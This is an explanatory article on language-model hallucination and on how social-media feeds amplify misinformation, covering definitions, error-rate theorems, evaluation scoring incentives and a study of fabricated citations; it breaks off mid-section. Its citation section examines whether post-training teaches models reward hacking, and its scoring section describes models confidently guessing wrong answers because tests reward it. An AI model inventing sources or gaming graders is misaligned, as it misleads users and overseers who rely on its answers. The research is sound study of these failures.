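# Language-model hallucination and the amplification of misinformation by recommender systems

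## What do "hallucination", "misinformation" and "amplification" mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent, confident-sounding falsehoods. Researchers call this hallucination. Recommender systems, the software that picks and orders the posts in a social media feed, can give false posts a larger audience than they would otherwise have. Researchers call the extra audience amplification. Both words have competing definitions, and a study's figures depend on which definition the researchers chose.

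Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example of hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of replying that they did not know. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match PGGB. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

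An example of amplification comes from Southport, England, where a 17-year-old murdered three girls on 29 July 2024. Shortly after the news broke, an account called "Europe Invasion" posted on X (formerly Twitter) that the suspect was "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant". He was British and born in the UK. The post drew more than four million views, according to Amnesty International's (2025) technical explainer on X's recommender system. Riots followed in several towns. X's main feed, For You, shows people posts by accounts they do not follow, and inflammatory posts in those weeks reached well beyond their authors' followers. Of 292 posts from the account of the far-right activist Tommy Robinson between 3 and 8 August, 15% passed a million views, when he had about 900,000 followers. Amnesty concedes that the feed may not be the only cause of this reach, since people use X more in a crisis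 and reshare posts to one another.

### Language models and hallucination

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers and not from hand-written rules. It estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. The pieces are tokens, meaning words or parts of words. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". To produce an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

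P(w₁w₂…wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". The formula has no term for whether the answer is true.

Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its numbers until it predicts the text in a very large collection well. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant using example answers, human or AI preferences and graded tasks, often aiming, among other things, to reduce falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can arise in pretraining even when the collection contains none.

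Hallucination, in its usual broad sense, is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its given sources do not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. In the unsupported case, a user supplies an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the model generates a summary in which the regulator rejected it. Anyone with the article can catch this mistake. In the false case, a model with no source document generates the claim that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885. No such animal existed, but a reader needs outside knowledge to catch the error.

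Researchers often call the vaccine error intrinsic and the tiger error extrinsic. Others speak of failures of faithfulness (to the input) and of factuality (to the world). The two pairs of terms aren't quite interchangeable. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is unfaithful but factual. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article is faithful but false. A test that only compares summaries with their sources will fail the first summary and pass the second, and a test that checks statements against the world will do the reverse. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes a related objection that the faithfulness/factuality pair conflates where an error came from with the standard the grader applied. The paper uses "extrinsic" only for gaps in what the model took from its training data.

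Some researchers would narrow the word further. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination from factuality. Judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas judging hallucination, on this view, only requires comparing the answer with the evidence the model was supposed to use. This makes measurement easier, but someone who asks a chatbot what PGGB stands for and gets a made-up answer has supplied no evidence to compare it with. The broad sense, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also adopts, fits that situation better.

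Another way to narrow the term is by cause. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) single out answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, when a model is asked repeatedly, in identical words, about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Only the random element in picking tokens changes between attempts. Kalai and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 when they asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, the first in March or July depending on how it is read, the second in June and the third in January. All were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

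Asking the same question repeatedly helps to tell this apart from a falsehood learned in training. A model that has absorbed a common misconception will tend to give the same wrong answer every time. Reasoning errors can also be consistent. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek's V3 model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the model processing text in chunks, called tokens, rather than individual letters, which makes letters hard for it to count. Their 2025 paper still classifies the miscount as an intrinsic hallucination, because the answer contradicts the user's prompt. Farquhar and colleagues would put a systematic failure like this in a separate category.

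Lying is different again, because a person who lies believes one thing and states another in order to deceive. Farquhar and colleagues use the word only in quotation marks, for a model that gives a false answer in pursuit of a reward. Showing this would take evidence that the same model answers correctly when a wrong answer earns no reward. The made-up birthdays don't need this explanation, since there is no sign that the model had learned the true date. Most tests only mark answers right or wrong, so a published hallucination rate usually includes errors with several different causes.

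### Misinformation and the labels researchers use

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who shares it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread in order to deceive. Whether a claim is disinformation can therefore depend on who shares it. For example, whoever made up a name for the Southport attacker may have known it was false, while many of those who passed it on presumably believed it. Because it is rarely possible to tell from a post what its author intended, most measurement covers misinformation as a whole.

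Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* that to measure how far a feed amplifies health misinformation, for example, researchers would first have to classify every item on the platform. Most studies therefore rate sources instead, because one list of ratings can cover millions of posts. Raters judge which websites or accounts repeatedly publish falsehoods, and the researchers then count every post from, or link to, a low-credibility source.

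Using source ratings to identify misinformation causes errors in both directions. An unreliable site's accurate football report is counted as misinformation, while a rumour that starts with an ordinary user or in a respectable newspaper is missed. These errors can change a study's findings. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran automated accounts on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections and compared the ranked feed with the chronological one, tracking both low-quality sources and specific election rumours. The ranked feed's effects on low-quality sources were mixed. For right-leaning accounts, they found evidence that it carried more rumours, a clearer result that source ratings alone would have missed.

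Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* also used both kinds of label, in October 2025, across four EU countries. Professional fact-checkers read posts on public-interest topics, sampled in proportion to how many people saw them, and judged about 25% of those on TikTok and 12% of those on YouTube to be false or misleading. The project also compared whole accounts and found that, per post and per thousand followers, low-credibility accounts drew about twice as many interactions as high-credibility ones on TikTok and about eleven times as many on YouTube. TikTok looks worse than YouTube on the first measure and much better on the second because the first is a share of what people see and the second is a rate of response to certain accounts. A headline about "the worst platform" could be based on either.

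### Recommender systems and amplification

A recommender system chooses and orders the items each user sees. X is the best-documented example because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes how the 2025 version fills the For You feed. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows ("in-network") and some from accounts they don't follow ("out-of-network"). It filters out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, ranks the rest, and mixes in advertisements. In the version X published in 2023, about half the candidates came from accounts the user followed, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). X ranks posts largely by predicted engagement. Engagement means the actions a platform can record, such as likes, replies, reposts and time spent watching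 or reading.

People use "amplification" for several things. Stray and colleagues found that it sometimes means no more than distribution, so that any widely seen post counts as amplified, and sometimes means that users saw a post they hadn't asked for. The more useful sense is comparative. Content is amplified to the extent that it reaches more people than it would have under some stated alternative, or baseline. Huszár and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, turned this into a formula. Twitter had kept 1% of its users on a chronological timeline when it introduced ranking in 2016, which gave the researchers a control group. Allowing for the different sizes of the two groups, their measure amounts to:

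amplification ratio = (reach under the ranked feed ÷ reach under the baseline) − 1

Reach is the number of users who encounter the content. An amplification ratio of 0% means the ranking makes no difference, and 50% means users of the ranked feed are 50% more likely to see the post than users of an unranked feed.

Whether a feed amplifies a post can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Consider a hypothetical platform with 10,000 users and a false post whose author has 400 followers. A chronological feed shows the newest posts from followed accounts, and 200 of the followers look before newer posts push this one out of sight. A most-popular list shows everyone the most reshared posts, and this post stays on it long enough for 1,500 people to see it. The platform's actual feed, which ranks posts by predicted engagement, shows it to 600 people, so it amplifies the post relative to the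 chronological feed but not the most-popular list.

| Baseline | Reach under the baseline | Reach under the actual feed | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 200 | 600 | +200% |
| Most-popular list | 1,500 | 600 | −60% |

The post, the platform and the audience of 600 are the same in both rows. The recommender tripled the post's reach compared with the chronological feed, but cut its reach by more than half compared with the popularity list.

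Measured amplification depends on the formula as well as the baseline. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measures the amplification of individual accounts by subtracting their appearances in the chronological feed from their appearances in the engagement feed. This makes famous accounts stand out, whereas a percentage increase would highlight obscure ones. An account that goes from 1 appearance to 10 gains 900% but only 9 appearances, while one that goes from 10,000 to 12,000 gains only 20% but 2,000 appearances.

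Most studies use the chronological feed as their baseline, which is reasonable where users follow accounts but isn't neutral. Stray and colleagues note that it rewards people who post often and has no defence against spam. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that it also draws on a different pool of posts, because X's For You feed includes posts from strangers and its chronological Following feed does not. Baseline reach among users with no link to the author is therefore zero, which leaves the ratio undefined.

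Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can also hide the effects of past amplification, because earlier rankings influence whom users follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* illustrates this with a simulation of 100 accounts. For 50 rounds, the ranking gave a chosen group an unearned boost, and each user had a 5% chance of following any account the ranking showed them. The simulation then compared the ranked feed with a chronological one over five more rounds. With only a small boost still in place, the favoured accounts appeared to get less exposure than in the chronological feed, and even with a very large boost, their measured amplification was barely above zero. This was because they had already gained so many followers that the chronological feed was full of their posts too.

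Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also gradually changes what people write, because they learn which messages spread. If that is right, comparing two orderings of the same posts misses part of ranking's effect.

The comparison still has some use, but a raw view count cannot measure amplification on its own. The Southport post's four million views show that a falsehood had a huge audience, not how much of that audience X's ranking added. Measuring that would require an estimate of how far the post would have spread under a specified alternative to that ranking.

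Hallucination and amplification both occur in systems that engineers optimise for something other than truth. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) describes the target for language models as coherent text that suits its context. The target for feeds is engagement, which means that algorithms can amplify content "regardless of accuracy or potential for harm", according to a July 2025 report by a UK parliamentary committee, quoted by the campaign group Foxglove.

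## Why does learning from text produce false statements?

Web text contains many falsehoods, and a model that learns to imitate it will repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues proved that even a model trained only on true statements should produce false ones, at a rate that depends on the kind of fact.

Their proof has to account for models that never err. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free collection. But both fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to give each text the same probability it has among all the text people write. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would make no errors either, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of text. The errors come from estimating the probabilities from only a sample of that text.

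### Generating valid text is harder than recognising it

The plausible texts on a subject are either valid texts, V, or errors, E, where an error is any text containing at least one falsehood. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each group. The training text comes only from V. The model's error rate is the probability that it generates a text in E.

Now consider the easier-looking task of judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. (If a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors, each would get exactly 1/|E|.) The misclassification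 rate is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong. The theorem links the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's output falls above the threshold and how often training text does.

A small invented example shows where the terms come from. Suppose there are 10 valid texts, all equally common, and 1,000 errors, so the threshold is 0.001. The model has learned six of the valid texts and gives each the correct probability of 0.1. It can't distinguish the other four from the errors, so it spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over those 1,004 texts. Each gets about 0.0004, which is below the threshold, so the rule rejects the four valid texts. These are 40% of the valid half of the test, or 20% of the whole test, so the misclassification rate is 0.2. The six accepted texts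 have a total probability of 0.6 both in the model and in real text, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.01 − 0, or 39%. The actual rate is 39.8%, because 1,000 of the 1,004 texts that share the 0.4 are errors.

The 2 in the formula cancels the halving that comes from mixing valid texts with errors in the test. The term |V|/|E| allows for guesses that happen to be valid. The model can also misclassify an error as valid by giving it a probability above the threshold. It will then generate that error more than twice as often as it appears in the test, so the factor of 2 still holds.

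The model in the example could avoid every error by giving all its probability to the six texts it knows. Its output would then always fall above the threshold, while real text does so only 60% of the time. That makes δ 0.4, and the guaranteed minimum disappears. Pretraining discourages this solution because it minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. This loss grows without limit as the probability of any training text approaches zero. Kalai and colleagues also give a more general argument. When all the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down together, the slope of the loss has size δ, so if δ isn't zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to approximate that rescaling should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ.

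A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero and still be wrong nearly all the time.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The minimum error rate depends on how hard it is to recognise a valid text, and birthdays are among the hardest cases. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing else about the person indicates which date is correct. A model that never saw the date in training can only guess or abstain.

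Putting a number on this requires knowing how often a birthday that comes up will be missing from the training data. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala addressed this problem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings so far is of a species seen only once, about one in five of the next sightings should be of a new species. Similarly, the share of training facts that occur exactly once estimates how much the training data has missed. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

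The later version of the theorem, which also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, has some correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the once-seen share, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. With s at 20%, δ at zero and a billion training examples, the minimum comes to about 19%. With only a million examples it falls below 8%, so the simple "20% in, 20% out" version needs a large dataset.

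The proof by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that training can't depend on answers that the data doesn't contain. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, so no learning method can do better than chance on them, whatever the architecture. The bound is also close to the best possible, because a program that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random on the rest is perfectly calibrated and has an error rate very near s.

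That program gets the once-seen birthdays right and makes errors only on birthdays it never saw. The once-seen birthdays serve only to estimate how many birthdays it never saw, so the result does not show that models forget whatever they have read only once.

Adding many "I don't know" replies to the training text doesn't help in this setting, because a calibrated model learns to abstain on a question as often as the people who wrote the text did. Whether those people knew an answer is unrelated to whether it appears in the model's training text.

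The formula sets no minimum for country capitals because each appears many times in the training data, so the once-seen share is close to zero. It sets none for spelling either, because spelling follows patterns. A model can learn to give "Greatings. How kan eye help?" a low probability without having seen that sentence. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same distinction with the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, which no rule determines, and the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which a model can work out without having seen it.

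However, a model can still get a fact wrong when it appears repeatedly in the training text. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and in other papers, so few references should occur only once, yet invented references have been a notorious form of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their clearest example of a poor model is an old-fashioned trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" in the same way, so when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. DeepSeek's V3 model miscounts letters for a similar reason, whereas the company's R1 model, which writes out intermediate reasoning,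 spells "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and correctly counts one D.

The once-seen bound has some experimental support. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models on 10,000 film records at a time, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied how often records repeated, which moved the once-seen share from 0% to 100%, and the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. A false share below the once-seen share is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

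They also reduced errors by making models miscalibrated. In language models that they fine-tuned on biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. Repetition makes the model overconfident about what it has learned, which leaves less probability for invented statements. These were controlled datasets of short facts, so it isn't clear that repetition would work as well in full-scale pretraining.

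Reducing the once-seen share may also reduce a model's ability to make discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that a new scientific discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement absent from the training data. If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, as in the original bound, a model would almost never make a discovery. The researchers instead assume that a small group of unseen statements have a reasonable chance of being true, and show that a model's expected rate of discovery then rises with the once-seen share. If each statement in the group has an even chance of being true, the model should produce one falsehood per discovery. In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more once-seen facts recovered more results published after their training data ended.

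### False and misleading patterns in the training text

The theorem assumes that the training text is true, but real text contains false claims, which lead to further errors. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, report that 2–3% of the factual claims in common web datasets are demonstrably false, and argue that this sets a minimum hallucination rate. That makes sense for a model that reproduces claims in proportion to how often they appear in its training text. A model that always gave the most common answer could do better, except where a misconception is more common than the truth. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

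Other claims were true when someone wrote them but are now out of date. Pretraining treats old and new pages alike, and without clear dates a model may mix outdated claims with current ones. Another source of error is that the model predicts each token from human-written text in training but continues from its own output in use, so one early mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

A model can also give a wrong answer that its training data never states, even when the data contains the right one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) traces many hallucinations to word associations that are frequent but misleading in context. In one example, a model is asked to name a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model names Elton John, who is English, because "successful singer" and "El" appear with his name far more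 often. Adding "He never watched the Lion King" makes the model even more likely to name Elton John, because he wrote songs for that film and the word "never" does little to weaken the association.

In their explanation, the size of each adjustment to a model during training depends partly on how often a combination of words occurs, so common combinations produce stronger associations than rare ones. When a prompt contains both kinds, the output depends on which associations are stronger in total.

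Sun and colleagues looked for the words responsible for a false output by keeping parts of the prompt, replacing the rest and checking whether the same output came back. When they gave GPT-4o the web address of a research paper and asked for a summary, it described a different and much more famous paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". It named the Adam paper again when they put fragments of the address after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. Two open models repeated the original false output more than 20% of the time, even when random tokens replaced three-quarters of the prompt.

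One of those models, Olmo-7B, has a public training collection of about 400 million documents, so the researchers could check more directly. They measured how often documents containing the trigger words also contained the words of the false output. That frequency had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger produced the false output. The correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the errors, and the researchers didn't estimate what share of all hallucinations arise this way. But the finding offers a plausible reason why models can get even much-repeated facts wrong, such as the titles of papers.

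### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no improvement in data or design can eliminate hallucination. They define it as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, and assume that each prompt has exactly one correct output. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number all the models of some broad class, such as those that run within a given time limit, and number all possible prompts. Then choose the correct answer to prompt 1 so that it differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to prompt 2 so that it differs from model 2's, and so on:

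| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. With more than two possible answers, one can choose the correct answer to the nth prompt so that it differs from the answers of the first n models. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many prompts.

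The argument is valid, but its "correct answers" are defined solely to differ from the models' answers. It gives no reason to think that the facts people ask chatbots about have this structure.

Mohsin and colleagues add a more natural example, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every case. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong on only finitely many programs. Adding a list of corrections for those programs would produce the solver that Turing ruled out, so the model must be wrong on infinitely many programs. Programmers do ask whether a loop will terminate, but the proof doesn't show that the failures are among the loops they ask about.

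Both arguments assume that the model answers questions instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models with outside sources of knowledge. But they maintain that a model trained only on examples will hallucinate under some possible set of correct answers once it answers any question beyond those examples. This is a much weaker claim than their title suggests, because that set of correct answers may never arise.

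In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) explains why a system that never errs on yes-or-no questions must sometimes abstain even when a question has a definite answer. In a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that responds to every statement with "yes", "no" or an abstention can answer "yes" to all the provable statements and "no" to all the refutable ones. The limit doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, and Imamura notes that the theorem doesn't show how often deployed systems err.

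A model may fail on infinitely many prompts and still make errors very rarely. Suppose users ask prompt 1 half the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, prompt 3 an eighth, and so on without end. A model that fails on every prompt from the 21st onwards would fail on less than one in a million of the questions users ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good data can make the probability of error as small as one likes, even when Xu's result holds.

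Their proof assumes that the training answers are correct and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. It relies on a model that memorises answers to all sufficiently short prompts. Nobody could build an assistant this way, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with prompt length. Still, the result weakens the argument that diagonalisation explains the errors people actually see, which Suzuki and colleagues attribute to the data and the learning method.

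A separate line of theory studies a more realistic task, in which the model sees examples from an unknown language (here, a set of strings) and must produce new valid text. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that some collections of languages become learnable in this sense only if the model is allowed to hallucinate at a certain rate, and that for others no rate below 100% is enough. These are also worst cases, and how closely human knowledge resembles them is an open question.

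For deployed assistants, the statistical argument seems more informative than the impossibility proofs, because people do ask about obscure citations and birthdays missing from the training data. But its minimum error rate depends on δ being small, and post-training can increase δ. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. An assistant that replaced its guesses with "I don't know" would have a large δ, because its output would no longer match the training text, but it could still judge accurately how likely its answers were to be right. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat hallucination as inevitable only in models that have had no post-training, and attribute its persistence largely to tests that reward guessing.

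## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 and has a 20% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. If it guesses, it should get 8 of the 40 right, for a total of 68 right and 32 wrong. If it abstains on all 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Guessing therefore gives higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly (68% against 60%), but a lower score when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones (36 against 60).

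Most tests of language models report accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is, because it always scores zero and at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. For example, a birthday guessed at random has a 1 in 365 chance.

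### Penalties for wrong answers

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while a right answer still earns one and an abstention zero. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is more than zero only when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

In the 100-question test, the guesser scores 68 − 32L and the abstainer always scores 60:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Guesser's score | Abstainer's score |
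|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 68 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −28 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −220 | 60 |

Guessing and abstaining have the same expected score when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.25, because the confidence threshold for answering, t, then equals the model's 20% chance of guessing right. A test can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer.

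No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. A made-up meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it abstained on the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Its low error rate had therefore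 depended on a tendency to abstain that a short instruction could remove.

To find out how common accuracy-style marking is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. They included SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to mark replies out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors should get 5 or 6. An honest abstention could therefore score below a partly false answer. The sample is small. Some evaluations credit abstention, but they seldom appear on the leaderboards that developers quote.

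The same researchers then tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from reducing hallucination. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple remedy, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. Gemini's error rate fell from about 28% to 9%, but its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. All four models showed the same trade-off, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the remedy. When the questions stated the penalty and the marking followed it, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty tested. (At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

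The experiment establishes the incentive but not how strongly it influences developers, since companies weigh many things besides leaderboard scores. Better marking alone would not solve the problem of wrong answers, because the threshold rule only helps a model that can estimate p. In the experiment, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, without the remedy, all four still gave so many wrong answers that they scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

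### Do models invent citations because training rewards them?

If post-training rewards answers that look well supported, it might teach models to invent sources. A grader who doesn't look up a reference will give a fake one as much credit as a real one. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the idea with predictions registered before any model had seen the questions.

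The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic science and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct source. Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints on them, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from three families of open models, whose developers publish the adjustable numbers, or parameters. Each family had a base version, saved after pretraining, and three later versions, saved after training on example answers, after training on preferences, and at final release. With four prompts per question, this gave 43,200 answers.

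On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base versions to 56.7% in the final ones. The base versions had a lower share because they seldom cited anything and an answer without citations counts as free of fabrication, not because they were more careful. The base version of OLMo-2, one of the three families, gave citations in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version.

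A clearer test is to change the prompt but not the model. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models (39.5 points) but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models (8.3 points). The difference between these changes is 47.8 points after correcting for citations that an automated database check had wrongly accepted as real, and 33.5 points without the correction.

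Longer answers have room for more citations, so Naboulsi also asked models for long answers without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations 28.4 percentage points more often when asked for citations than when asked for long answers. In another prompt, Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% with the plain question to 32%.

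Adding three more checkpoints barely changed the increase for post-trained models but reduced the 47.8-point gap to 41.5 points. It also undermined the finding about base models, because the base version of Qwen2.5-72B behaved much like a post-trained model. It fabricated citations in 47.8% of its answers to the plain questions and 71.7% when asked for sources, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

The registered prediction about training failed. If models fabricate only because they can't find the right source, they should behave similarly on obscure works and on works that don't exist. Naboulsi expected that reward hacking would instead make fabrication rise especially steeply on obscure works, which are real but which the model is unlikely to have memorised. Fabrication rose with post-training on all three kinds of question, and the rise was not significantly steeper on obscure works than on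 well-known ones. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the target size. With fifteen, it had an 83% chance, and the estimated rise was slightly less steep on obscure works than on well-known ones.

The timing of the rise in fabrication also does not fit well with reward hacking. Most of the rise had occurred by the end of training on example answers, a stage in which a model imitates text and earns no reward for its own answers. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base level after that stage and 17 times after preference training, and the final stage did not increase them further. The example answers may have encouraged the model to cite sources, but that would not be reward hacking, in which a model exploits a grader.

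A careless grader would prefer the models that fabricate more, which supports the reward account. Naboulsi built a scoring model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they were in a standard format. On pairs of answers from a model family it wasn't trained on, it scored the post-trained answer higher 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the scores mostly reflected that number. But this scoring model is a stand-in for the developers' own graders, and doesn't show what those graders rewarded.

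Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources without being able to look them up will invent some, even if it was never rewarded for doing so. To separate the effect of reward from that of instruction-following, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the results.

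The absolute rates are also less certain than the differences. A language model with web access judged most of the citations, and only Naboulsi checked the labels, by hand, in a sample of 150. In that sample, the model caught 78% of the fabrications, and about 22% of the citations it labeled fabricated were real.

Naboulsi also looked for signs of fabrication in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model. Given one real and one fabricated citation on new questions, a simple classifier trained on that activity picked out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on true and false statements in general did no better than chance on the citations. A pattern that a classifier can detect doesn't necessarily influence the model's output, so the next step is to find out what inside a model determines whether it answers.

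### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affected one another.

When the model was only continuing text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar, but a sport is the natural way to finish the sentence. When a user asked the model, as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

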